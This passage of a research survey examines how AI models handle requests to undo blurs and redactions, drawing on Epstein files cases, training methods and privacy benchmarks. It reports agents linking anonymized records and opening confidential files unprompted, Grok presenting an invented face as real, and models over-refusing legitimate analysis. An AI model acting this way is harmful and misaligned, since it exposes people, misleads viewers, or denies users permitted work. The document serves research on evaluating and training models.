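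However, the theory is only as good as the norms it relies on. Nissenbaum accepts that critics may call her trust in them naive, because powerful people often shape what others regard as normal. The theory can also be hard to apply. According to *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026), models that read images mostly treat privacy as fixed by the type of information. But giving an exact location can be harmless for a picture of a landmark and intrusive for a picture of someone's home. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play people who held private information, and the models shared it both with people who were entitled to it and with people who weren't.

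### What a blur adds

Even on the harm view, a blur is useful information, because a model can almost never predict what will happen to the person it names, and the blur helps it estimate the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that users upload pictures of 1,000 strangers, and that naming them would seriously endanger 50. Somebody has blurred 30 of these 50 people, and 19 of the other 950. The chance that a blurred person is in danger is then

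30 / (30 + 19) ≈ 61%

compared with 5% for the whole group. A model that cared only about harm should therefore be much more careful with the blurred faces. But if software had automatically blurred half of the 950 people who weren't in danger, the figure would fall to 30 / (30 + 475), or about 6%, and the blur would add almost nothing. A blur that someone applied to one face by hand is much better evidence than one that a program applied to everybody.

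In the same example, 20 of the 50 people in danger have no blur. Perhaps they don't know that the picture exists, or somebody else posted it. The Associated Press found more than 100 images of one young woman in the Epstein files. The Justice Department had blacked out nearly all of them, but the last showed her whole face. The missing redaction is no reason to think she minded being seen in that picture any less than in the others.

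A missing blur is therefore not permission. This is a serious problem for treating a blur or other mark as a veto, because people who had no chance to hide get no protection. Treating concealment as evidence of a wish for privacy works better here, since a model can have other reasons to think that someone would want privacy, such as a hospital gown or a child's age.

A mark is especially useful when an outsider wouldn't otherwise guess what someone wanted. Rumbold and Wilson imagine a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman sitting in her garden with her hair down. A villager in England who didn't know her customs might see no reason not to share it. Rumbold and Wilson suggest people should consider the norms of minority groups as well as the majority's. If she had blurred her hair, the villager could have seen that somebody didn't want it shown, even without knowing anything about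 Judaism.

The evidence view and the harm view still differ on wishes that protect nobody from harm. A man might blur himself in an old holiday picture because he hated his haircut. If his cousin wants to remove the blur for a private laugh, the model may help under the harm view, but under the evidence view it should give the man's wish some weight. This is a difference in values, but not much depends on it in cases like this one.

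### Redactions that protect the powerful

Officials and companies redact things too, sometimes for their own benefit. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed a photograph of President Trump from its public Epstein files. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche cited the protection of victims, but admitted the department didn't believe the picture showed any victims. The Associated Press found that the department had blacked out the names of lawyers and public figures, although the department said it had told staff to redact only information about victims and their families.

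A veto would require a model to defend all of these redactions. Giving the veto only to the concealed person wouldn't solve the problem, because a public figure could then keep his own name hidden. It would be worse to give it only to the person who did the concealing, since a photographer who blurred a woman at her request could later unblur her without asking her.

If a model instead judges which redactions are justified, appearances can mislead it. In one of the Epstein files, the Justice Department had blacked out the face of the Mona Lisa. 404 Media's *The DOJ Redacted a Photo of the Mona Lisa* (2026) treated this as absurd until the department explained that the original image had a victim's face laid over the painting. A model could easily have concluded that the redaction was unnecessary because the woman in the painting died centuries ago.

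It seems better to compare the two possible mistakes. If a model exposes a victim because it wrongly thought a redaction was corrupt, nobody can undo the exposure. If it leaves a corrupt redaction in place, reporters can go to court for the original and members of Congress can ask to read it. This favors caution about a young woman's covered face, but much less so about a covered sentence describing a department's decision, because revealing that sentence is unlikely to endanger anyone.

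### Requesters who could go elsewhere

A common objection to any refusal is that a determined user will find another tool. This is largely right for text hidden under a drawn box, which anyone can copy and paste, but less persuasive when identification takes effort. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot to name an anonymous blogger and 900 give up when it declines, the refusal has prevented most of the attempts, although the other 100 may include the most dangerous people.

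A model's decision to identify an anonymous author also affects more people than a librarian's decision to do so for one reader, because the model will probably do the same for everyone who asks in a similar way. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to an assault, a million answers would lead to about 100 assaults. People who are never named may suffer too, because easier re-identification gives them reason to stop posting.

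Defenders of access can reply that a million refusals would also turn away many relatives, historians and reporters with good reasons for asking, so a blanket refusal is hard to justify. But this reply fits poorly with the objection that users can go elsewhere. A wrongful refusal does the historian little harm if other tools are easy to find, and if they are hard to find, a refusal gives the blogger real protection. In either case, the blogger can't become anonymous again once identified, while the historian can usually explain the project and repeat the request.

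### Six cases

The table shows what each view would recommend in six cases, taking each in its most reasonable form.

| Request | Veto | Evidence of a wish | Expected harm | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the user's own damaged photograph | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Unblur an abuse victim's face | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, as an exception |
| Work out an official's name in a disputed release | Refuse | Often help | Help if a false accusation is unlikely | Help |
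| Name an anonymous harasser | Refuse | Help the target report it | Help the target report it | Help |
| Test whether the user's own dataset is really anonymous | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Reveal text an agent found under a failed redaction | Refuse | Usually leave it out | Depends on the text | Help |

Nobody hid anything in the damaged photograph, so there is no wish to respect. In the dataset case, the user did the concealing and wants to know whether it works, so the model could help even if whoever concealed something had a veto over attempts to undo it.

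A thief could also claim to own a stolen dataset. A model can reduce this risk by reporting how many records it could link to a person, and which details made that possible, without listing the names. That gives an honest owner most of what they need to fix the problem and is of little use to a thief. An owner who wants to check the links can supply some of the real names, which a thief probably doesn't have.

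In the case of the victim's face, the access view gives the right answer only with an exception for serious harm. Most people who favor open information would accept that exception. But to apply it, a model has to work out whether a blurred face might belong to a victim, so it can't simply ignore the blur.

Four of the six redacted names that Ro Khanna read out in the House came from a police lineup. According to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*, the four names were on a list of 20 in a document that also had 20 redacted photographs, and the list's purpose wasn't clear. The other two men appeared in much more informative documents. One of these, an FBI document from 2019, called the billionaire Leslie Wexner a "co-conspirator", though his representative says a prosecutor told his lawyers that year that he was a source of information and not a target.

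Khanna responded that if some of the men had no connection to Epstein's crimes, people should report that too. A correction helps only if it reaches everyone who heard the names. A model should therefore be more willing to help uncover a name when the surrounding text explains what the person did. If it has only an unexplained list, naming someone invites readers to imagine an accusation.

Public officials still have some claim to privacy. Devine argues in *The Political Privacy Dilemma* that the public has an interest in political leaders having some privacy. It is reasonable to look for a minister's name in a record of a government decision, but usually not in a medical file.

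Someone who sends threats from an anonymous account clearly wants to stay hidden, but that wish deserves little weight. This is a good reason not to treat a wish for concealment as a veto. In *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1999) argued that protecting anonymity now takes more than withholding a name, because other details can also be used to get at a person. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) summarizes her view as a concern with whether others can reach you, and gives the example of criminals who may not mind being known as long as they escape punishment. The harasser's target has a strong claim to be able to reach him, since he can already reach her.

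The name a model suggests for an anonymous harasser may be wrong. When Wen and Li tested some of the strongest AI agents, fewer than half of the names the agents suggested were right. The person who claims to be the target may also be lying. A stalker could claim that a woman who criticized him anonymously is harassing him. A model can still help a real target save the messages, find the platform's reporting tools and write a statement for the police, who may be able to get the account's records. This is safer than guessing a name, and the records are better evidence.

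When a redaction fails, an agent summarizing a court filing may receive the covered words before anything shows that a box lay over them. Rumbold and Wilson say that if your neighbours are arguing so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you can't have a duty not to hear, but you still have a duty not to listen closely or repeat what you hear. By this reasoning, the agent did nothing wrong by receiving the text, but should normally leave it out of the summary.

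What else the agent should do depends on who is asking. If the user prepared the filing, the agent should warn her immediately, because she may still be able to replace the file. If she is a lawyer who received it from an opponent, she may have legal duties that she can meet only if she knows about the mistake. A reporter reading a public filing might want the hidden text itself. In that case, the agent's response should depend mostly on what the text contains. Evidence of a bribe might be disclosed, but a victim's address should stay hidden.

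Across the six cases, the evidence view and the harm view lead to similar advice. The veto and access views differ from them mainly because each fixes the answer regardless of who is concealed. A fixed answer is easier to apply and harder for a user to manipulate, which is an advantage for a model that can't check what it is told. But neither view works well in the harasser's case, because a veto would protect him and the access view would have the model name him on poor evidence.

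### Drawing the line by role

The nonprofit investigative group Decoherence Media made these decisions about real photographs when it built the Epstein Photo Network, a searchable website that identifies more than 400 people in pictures from the Epstein files. Craig (2026) reported on the site for *The Guardian* in *Why data sleuths are archiving the Jeffrey Epstein files*. The group's co-founder Tristan Lee explained how it decided whom to name in an interview with Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

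The group removed a woman from the site and deleted every picture that included her if there was any indication, such as court documents or her own testimony, that Epstein had abused her. It didn't try to identify the many young women, often connected to modelling, who had no clear role in Epstein's life. It did name people with a clearer connection, such as his employees.

Three women had credible claims that Epstein had abused them, but they had also been important to his operations, for example as recruiters or assistants. The group decided to name them.

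The Justice Department's redactions were a poor guide to whom to hide. Lee said that the first release included nearly 100 naked pictures of one prominent victim, so Decoherence had to hide people whom the department had exposed. It considered what each person had done and what had happened to them, and didn't treat the lack of a redaction as permission to reveal someone.

The group also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to name someone. It set its face recognition software to favor missing people over misidentifying them, and Lee reviewed uncertain matches by hand. A young woman could stay unnamed without proving she was a victim, as long as nobody could show she had another role. This seems right, because omitting a model who once attended a party does little harm to someone searching the site for Epstein's associates, while including her could harm her a great deal.

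The decision about the three women is harder to assess. A veto would have protected them, and the harm view might have too, since publicity can hurt an abuse victim whatever she did later. Decoherence judged that the women's part in harming others outweighed that risk. Reasonable people could disagree, but the group at least decided case by case, with evidence about each woman.

A chatbot would struggle to do the same. The project took about two months, and Lee looked through all 25,000 images. The main image-recognition service cost about $200, and he said his own time was by far the biggest expense. He spent much of that time on checks that a user in a hurry would skip. The group published its code, so someone else could presumably run a similar search without the exclusions.

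Other archives have gone further in protecting people. Epstein Exposed, which hosts the released documents, found it was showing nude photographs of a young survivor that the department had failed to redact. Within three days it had withdrawn 1,793 documents. It blocked everything that appeared on any of several researchers' block lists, including Lee's. This will hide some harmless documents, but a survivor is still protected if one researcher misses a problem and another catches it.

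### Why honesty is a separate question

Even if the access view were completely right and nobody had any claim to stay hidden, it would still be wrong for a model to invent a face and let the requester believe it is the real one. People who care most about access to information have the most reason to object, because the invented face gives the requester a false belief and may lead them to stop looking for the truth.

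This is a different wrong from a breach of privacy. Mainz remarks in a footnote that it would be strange if producing a false belief about someone violated that person's privacy. If he is right, Grok's picture of the masked officer in Minneapolis may not have violated the officer's privacy, but it harmed other people. PolitiFact (2026) reported that Steven Grove, a Missouri gun shop owner whom social media users wrongly accused, resembled the man in the AI-generated images. A rule against presenting invented images as recovered ones might have protected Grove, but a rule about respecting concealment would not have, because he hadn't concealed anything.

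A warning in the chat is not enough, because people share pictures without the conversation that produced them. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the invented face was already circulating with a name attached late on the day of the shooting. If a model draws a missing face at all, the picture itself should show which part is invented, perhaps by leaving that part as a rough sketch. A sketch is harder to mistake for a photograph than a realistic face with a label in the corner, which users can crop out.

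A model should also be honest when it refuses. If a black box has replaced a face, the model should explain that nothing remains to recover, instead of citing only privacy. If readable text remains under a box, the model can decline to repeat it, but it shouldn't deny that the text is there.

When a model infers what was hidden, an honest answer includes its reasons and the alternatives. If it works out a redacted surname from the width of the bar and 20 other names fit equally well, it should say so. Even a correct guess would mislead if the model presented it as something it had read in the file.

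A model can still invent a masked character's face for a novelist, because nobody will take the result as evidence about a real person. But labeling a face as invented doesn't always make it acceptable. Even a clearly labeled drawing of a child whose face is hidden in the Epstein files could bring her more attention.

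## How can a model be trained to decide by context?

Most requests to undo concealment call for something between full compliance and a flat refusal. Suppose a woman uploads a school photograph from the 1960s and asks a model to "fix" it. Damp has stained one corner, and whoever posted the picture online blurred one girl's face.

The model can repair the stain, leave the blur alone, and explain that too little of the face survives to recover it. If the woman needs a picture for a short story, the model can draw a different girl in a different classroom and label it fictional. If she blurred the face herself before sharing the picture, the model can check whether the blur is strong enough and suggest a solid box instead. If she is looking for a lost half-sister, it can suggest the school or a family tracing service, which could pass on a letter without revealing an address.

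Sometimes the model has to ask what she wants the picture for, but the question is useful only if her answer could change the reply. If she just wants the girl's real face, the missing detail can't be recovered whatever her purpose, so the model can tell her that without asking.

### One request, two replies

Suppose a hospital report has a black box over a patient's name on page 3, and the name is still in the PDF. Two people upload the file and ask, "What's under the box on page 3?" The first says she works for the hospital and is about to publish the report. A good reply might be:

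> The box covers a patient's name, but the name is still in the file and anyone could copy it. I recommend not publishing this version. If you replace the name in the original document and export a new PDF, I can check that one too.

The second says he downloaded the report from the hospital's website and wonders who the patient is:

> It's a patient's name, so I won't repeat it. The box doesn't remove the text, and the hospital should know that. I can help you write to its privacy office, or summarize what the report says about the treatment.

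Neither reply contains the name, so if the first user lied about her job, she learns only that the redaction failed. The man could use the explanation in the second reply to copy the name himself. Leaving out the explanation would avoid this, but the name would stay exposed to every later reader until somebody else noticed.

### Training on reasons

The simplest way to teach a model what to refuse is to train it on examples of refusals, but it may learn when to refuse without learning why. Some developers therefore start from written principles instead. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. For requests to undo redaction or blurring, a suitable principle might be "Don't present invented details as recovered ones."

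In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether giving reasons works better than stock refusals. They trained small models on 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful requests. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in one test when its training replies began with a stock apology and then gave a reason. It answered 71% when the apology was removed, and 80% when the reasons named the specific action requested. In all three cases, it complied with between 2% and 6% of harmful requests. For redaction, this suggests training on replies such as "this would identify a patient" instead of "I can't help with redacted content".

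Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason over a policy before it answers. Developers first give a reasoning model a request with the relevant policy to consult, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model discards unsafe answers. Developers then train on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers without the policy text, so the model has to learn to apply the policy from memory. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and training favors those that score well.

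More detailed rules don't always help. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that models given long safety rules tended to put harmless requests in prohibited categories that didn't apply. A long policy on blurred images could lead a model to refuse to sharpen a scanned recipe.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this training for GPT-5. Older models learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, so a small change of wording could turn a refusal into full compliance. Safe-completion training grades the answer itself, and the model learns to choose among answering directly, giving only the safe part of the help, and declining with a reason and an alternative.

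During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how helpful an answer is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s

An answer can help indirectly, for instance by offering a safe alternative. The table shows invented scores for three answers to "Unblur the woman on the left."

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented face, presented as hers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
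| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation that her face can't be recovered, with the rest of the photograph sharpened | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The third answer gets by far the highest reward, but only if the safety policy covers invented details. Under a policy that protects only private information, the first answer might get s = 1, because an invented face reveals nothing true about the woman. Its reward would then be 0.9, and training would encourage the model to invent faces.

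Yuan and colleagues compared a model given refusal training with an otherwise identical version given safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. In a comparison of released models, they judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% for the older o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways too, so the first comparison is better evidence for the method.

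The human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues also used automatic graders on about 9,000 prompts, including requests for private information about other people. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in every category, including private information. This is encouraging, but a request to find someone's address is different from a request to undo a redaction.

Grading answers doesn't settle cases where the same answer is safe for one requester and harmful for another, such as a dataset's owner and someone who stole it. Graders can read the request as well as the answer, but they know no more than the model does about who is asking.

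### Training on contextual integrity

Other researchers have trained models directly on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan et al. (2025) used about 700 artificial scenarios in which an assistant has a task and a mix of personal details, some required for the task and others restricted. To book a party, for example, an assistant might need the customer's name, the date and the number of guests, but not her finances or medical history.

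The model first reasons about which details are appropriate to share, then writes its message. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the reward as

R = (required details included ÷ all required details) − (restricted details included ÷ all restricted details)

A message in the wrong format scores −1. A booking message with all three required details and one of the two restricted ones scores 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. Sharing everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as sharing nothing, so the model can't do well by always sharing or always withholding.

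The researchers then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark for AI agents that handle messages and use tools. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives these leak rates:

| Model | Untrained | Told to reason about context | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
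| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% |

Instructions alone reduced Mistral's leaks the most, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Training brought it back up to 1.84. Llama's leak rate didn't improve. It started low, perhaps partly because the model did so little, with a helpfulness score of only 1.05.

The reward is based on exact keyword matches, which is a serious weakness for re-identification. A model can avoid the keyword by replacing a scientist's name with her job title and both her employers, but still identify her.

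*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the keywords with human judgment. In 1,350 scenarios, 599 people compared pairs of answers and explained what each answer leaked or left out. A judge model read these explanations before scoring new answers to the same scenario. For one small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, training on these scores raised the share of answers that leaked nothing and left out nothing necessary from 19.1% to 32.6%, compared with 21.9% for the keyword reward. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% without training on either reward, so a more capable model may matter more than the choice of reward.

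Such training also has limited precision, since two people judging the same answer agreed on whether it leaked something only 78.4% of the time.

None of this work trained models on redactions. Its scenarios give an agent private details and test whether it shares them, which closely resembles finding text that remains in a file under a redaction box. They don't teach a model to admit that an image no longer contains the details of a face, so training for that would need separate examples.

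For images, the closest work concerns location. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* uses what a picture shows to determine how much location detail a model should give, with three levels from almost nothing to an exact place. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave too much detail 43.6% of the time and too little 9.1% of the time. Fine-tuning (further training on suitable examples) changed these rates to 13.2% and 22.6%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered gave 30.7% and 10.8%, so neither method was better on both measures.

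*Steering Vision-Language Models* also predicted the right level from the model's internal activity before it answered. These predictions were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the model's own answers, so some of the failures occur because the model doesn't use information it already has. *Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) reports another kind of failure, in which image models trained to refuse questions about private details still revealed them when completing a sentence.

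### Pairs that differ in one fact

To teach a model that context matters, developers can keep the material and the request the same and change one fact about the situation.

| Material and request | What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A PDF with a failed redaction: "What's under the box?" | Requester | Its author: warn her and explain the repair | A curious reader: don't repeat the name |
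| A photograph of a masked man: "Draw his whole face" | Purpose | A comic: draw an obviously fictional character | Finding him: explain that the camera didn't record his lower face |
| A memo with one name blacked out: "Who is this?" | Concealed person | The official who approved a contract: give the likely names and the reasons | An employee who reported harassment: decline |

In the last row, the versions of the memo have to differ by at least a sentence, because the text around the redaction bar is the model's only evidence of who is concealed. Everything else should stay the same, including the length of the bar.

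Wang and Zhang (2026) built 1,026 test pairs for *MPCI-Bench* in a similar way. For each photograph, a model wrote one story in which sharing it was appropriate and another in which it wasn't. They kept a pair only if both stories passed a quality check. The same procedure could produce training data.

Developers probably need to write such pairs deliberately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied the description of the user and found that this extremely rarely turned an answer into a refusal. Ordinary records of a model's behaviour would therefore contain few cases in which context changed the answer.

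*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) tested the value of pairs on political persuasion, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate from 9.47% to 84.75% for harmful political requests, but also from 2% to 74% for harmless questions in a standard test.

In a separate comparison, the researchers added harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore wrongly refused about 443 fewer requests but answered 64 more harmful ones. That tradeoff looks good for most requests to sharpen a picture, but it could be bad if the 64 answers named abuse victims.

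### Why "unblur" is a poor signal

Suppose 1,000 training requests contain the word "unblur", and the right response to 950 of them is to decline. A model that always declines when it sees the word is right 95% of the time without looking at the pictures. If half the requests are instead harmless ones about out-of-focus holiday photographs, the same rule is right only half the time, so the model has to learn to use other information, such as the picture. The data also need harmful requests without the word, such as "make her face clearer".

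Kim and Kim showed that a small number of training examples can make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions containing a particular word. They added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, down from 88%. Attaching the refusal to any of four other words left the figure at 88% or higher.

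Image editors seem to have a similar problem. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions each. The 2025 versions of Gemini and GPT Image refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with harmful instructions. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as to improve the quality, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. They also blocked about a fifth of the requests to obscure or anonymize something in an unsafe picture, which a privacy rule should encourage.

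A stated purpose can also become a trigger. If every training example with the words "I'm a journalist" ends in full help, the model may learn to help whenever it sees that phrase. The training data should therefore include journalists who ask for a victim's name and don't get it. It should also include pairs of requests in which the stated purpose changes but the answer doesn't. For example, a solid black box leaves no information to recover, whether a detective or a stalker is asking.

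### What training can't settle

Even a well-trained model can't check most of what users tell it, but it can give more weight to a claim when a lie would do little harm. Someone who falsely claims to be writing a comic gets a drawing of a fictional man, but someone who falsely claims to be a woman's brother could get her name.

A model may also fail to notice a blur or a synthetic face. Even if it recognizes that something is private, it may still leak it. Wang and Zhang found that when GPT-4o was given short descriptions and asked whether an image should be shared, it answered correctly 96% of the time. But when it acted as an agent in situations where sharing was inappropriate, it leaked visual information 90.4% of the time. Training should therefore have the model practice acting in such situations as well as answering questions about what is appropriate.

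Agents may also re-identify people without being asked. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find out why customers are leaving bad reviews. The agent might match a pseudonymous reviewer to a real person to look up her order. Training on requests to unmask people wouldn't cover this, because the owner never asked for that. Developers would need examples of whole tasks, with rewards for not searching for the name at all. Some of the agents in Wen and Li's tests withheld a name only after sending it to a search engine.

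Small leaks can also add up over long use. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports that GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as tasks increased from one to 40. Running the same prompt five times raised them to 25.1%.

Openly released models are the hardest case, because the provider's safeguards don't come with them. Yang and colleagues ran a version of Alibaba's Qwen image editor on their own computer, and it refused none of their 5,940 requests. Users can also retrain these models, and *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless, high-quality training data can break a model's ability to judge what is appropriate to share. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records should therefore retest how the model handles private information.

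### Safeguards outside the model

Developers can also check an agent's messages without retraining the model. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker lists who would send which information to whom, classifies each flow as appropriate or inappropriate, and has the agent leave out information that would be inappropriate to share. On the PrivacyLens benchmark, it reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.06% to 8.32%. In a more realistic test, in which o3 worked with three live tools, the rate fell less, from 28.6% to 16.7%.

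Image filters can catch requests that a model misses. A provider could store digital fingerprints of the Epstein photographs and block attempts to fill in the covered faces, however users word the request. But a filter that checks only what a picture shows will also block people who want to protect someone. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that a commercial image service's filters twice rejected a request to disguise Taylor Swift's face in a photograph. A better filter would distinguish between adding a blur and removing one.

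Account checks can supply some of the context that a conversation lacks. A provider could confirm that a user works for a hospital before letting her test whether patients can be re-identified from its data. It could also connect requests that look harmless separately, as Li's did when he split up his search for the scientists. But a confirmed job doesn't prove a good purpose, since a hospital employee may be looking up a neighbour. Requiring identification would also deter some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including victims of harassment.

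Labels on generated images help people who see a picture later. A provider can attach a signed record of how the image was made or edited, but a screenshot doesn't keep that record. An invisible watermark in the pixels is harder to lose. Neither necessarily shows which part of a picture is invented, and viewers of the Minneapolis picture needed to know that too.

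## How can such decisions be tested?

A developer who has trained a model to weigh context needs to know whether the model does so or has only learned to refuse more often. No published test seems to measure exactly this for redaction and blurring. The closest is InferLink, which Ko and colleagues built to test when AI agents link anonymized records to known people.

### The same records under three requests

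Each InferLink case contains two small tables. One might list a shop's known customers and the other its anonymous reviewers, with ten people in each and exactly one person in both. The tables share five columns. Three describe common traits, such as the type of product someone buys, and two hold rarer facts, such as an unusual number of refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own, which the agent needs for ordinary analysis.

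For each of 60 pairs of tables, Ko and colleagues varied only the request, using three versions for a total of 180 cases. The first is for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second is to check whether any anonymous reviewer is also a customer. The third is for the agent to find a specific customer, CUST-2847, among the reviewers.

o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 each attempted every case, then did so again with a privacy-aware system prompt. The prompt's instructions were not to link records across the two files, to refuse requests to identify an individual, and to offer aggregate statistics instead. "Useful work" in the table is a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task.

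| Request | Model | Made the link | Refused | Made the link, with privacy prompt | Useful work | Useful work, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 0% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Find any match | o4-mini | 48% | 0% | 7% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
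| Find any match | GPT-5 | 85% | 3% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Find any match | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Find a named target | o4-mini | 72% | 10% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Find a named target | GPT-5 | 85% | 12% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Find a named target | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

(The paper's own tables disagree about one group of o4-mini cases, so its 48% may be 52%.)

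The results for ordinary requests are the most worrying. Claude 4.5 made the link in 46 of 60 cases, even though nobody had asked it to identify anyone.

When the request did ask for identification, the models rarely refused. o4-mini made fewer links than the others mainly because it was worse at matching, not because it declined to try. In 20 cases where the clues were places and times, GPT-5 refused five when the request named a target and none when it named nobody. Ko and colleagues suggest that a request with both a named target and locations looks more like an attempt to track someone. That is plausible, though 20 cases is a small sample.

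A refusal can also come too late to prevent the link. In one group of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 made the link every time and also refused in one of them. This is possible because a link counts if it appears anywhere in the conversation.

The privacy prompt nearly eliminated linking for both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. When the request named a target, Claude's score for useful work fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5 still scored 0.82. So most of the work evidently didn't depend on the link, even though the user had asked for a person. Claude seems to have refused legitimate analysis along with the identification.

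InferLink counts every link as a failure, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect privacy score. The test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes justified linking from unjustified linking. A shop that suspects its own staff of writing fake reviews may have a good reason to check, and the scenarios give the analyst permission to use both tables. The tables are also tiny and contain no near-duplicates that could cause wrong matches, so the rates probably overstate how often agents would succeed on large, messy records.

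The three models are now old. Wen and Li's tests included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of InferLink.

### What other tests measure

Most privacy tests for agents, such as PrivacyLens, hide nothing from the model, so they can't show how it treats a redaction. The same seems true of the tests that Tamber and colleagues list for agents that browse the web, remember earlier conversations or work in groups.

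Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, looked instead at what agents open. Some of their 1,182 cases include a file marked "CONFIDENTIAL: DO NOT READ" that the agent can open but doesn't need. The label signals that someone wants the contents kept private, but nothing technically hides them. Across all seven kinds of unnecessary access they tested, the rate at which the ten agents took in data they didn't need ranged from 6.8% of cases for the small Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

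Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more unnecessary data. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes the same tendency in CI-Work, a test of office tasks. A test that scores only privacy therefore favors weak agents, and Zhang and colleagues also report rates for only the tasks that agents completed.

For images, the best-developed work concerns location. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, had people label 1,200 real photographs with how much location detail a model should give: an exact place, only a city or country, or less than that. The best of 14 models matched the label 49.7% of the time. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% of the photographs and too little for 7.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave too much for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%.

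Telling a model to respect privacy doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, adding a fixed privacy policy to Llama-3.2-11B's prompt reduced the share of answers with too much detail from 40.7% to 23.9%. But the share with too little detail rose from 20.6% to 40.7%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

Other image tests measure what models can work out. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 50 models could connect faces, documents and other clues to the right person among 40 invented people. It scored a refusal as a failure to connect them and did not consider whether the user had a good reason for the request.

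A few tests do cover parts of images. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) asked models about private objects in photographs taken by blind people. When a mask covered the whole object, one model's score fell from 0.915 to 0.435, and another's from 0.806 to 0.145. *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with blurred and masked pictures. Both measure how well the covering works, not whether a model tries to get around it.

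*SituationalPriv*, a set of 440 images for testing judgement in context, criticizes some earlier tests for blurring sensitive regions, because blurring degrades the image. However, a test of how AI systems respond to concealment needs to keep the blur.

| Test | Deliberate concealment? | Does the right answer depend on context? |
|---|---|---|
| InferLink | Yes, removed identities | No, every link is a failure |
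| AgentDoxx | Yes, edited interviews | No |
| PrivacyLens | No | Yes |
| *PrivacyPeek* | Partly, files marked as confidential | Yes, on what the task needs |
| Location disclosure | No | Yes |
| *MultiPriv* | No | No |
| *Beyond Blanket Masking* | Yes, masked objects | No |

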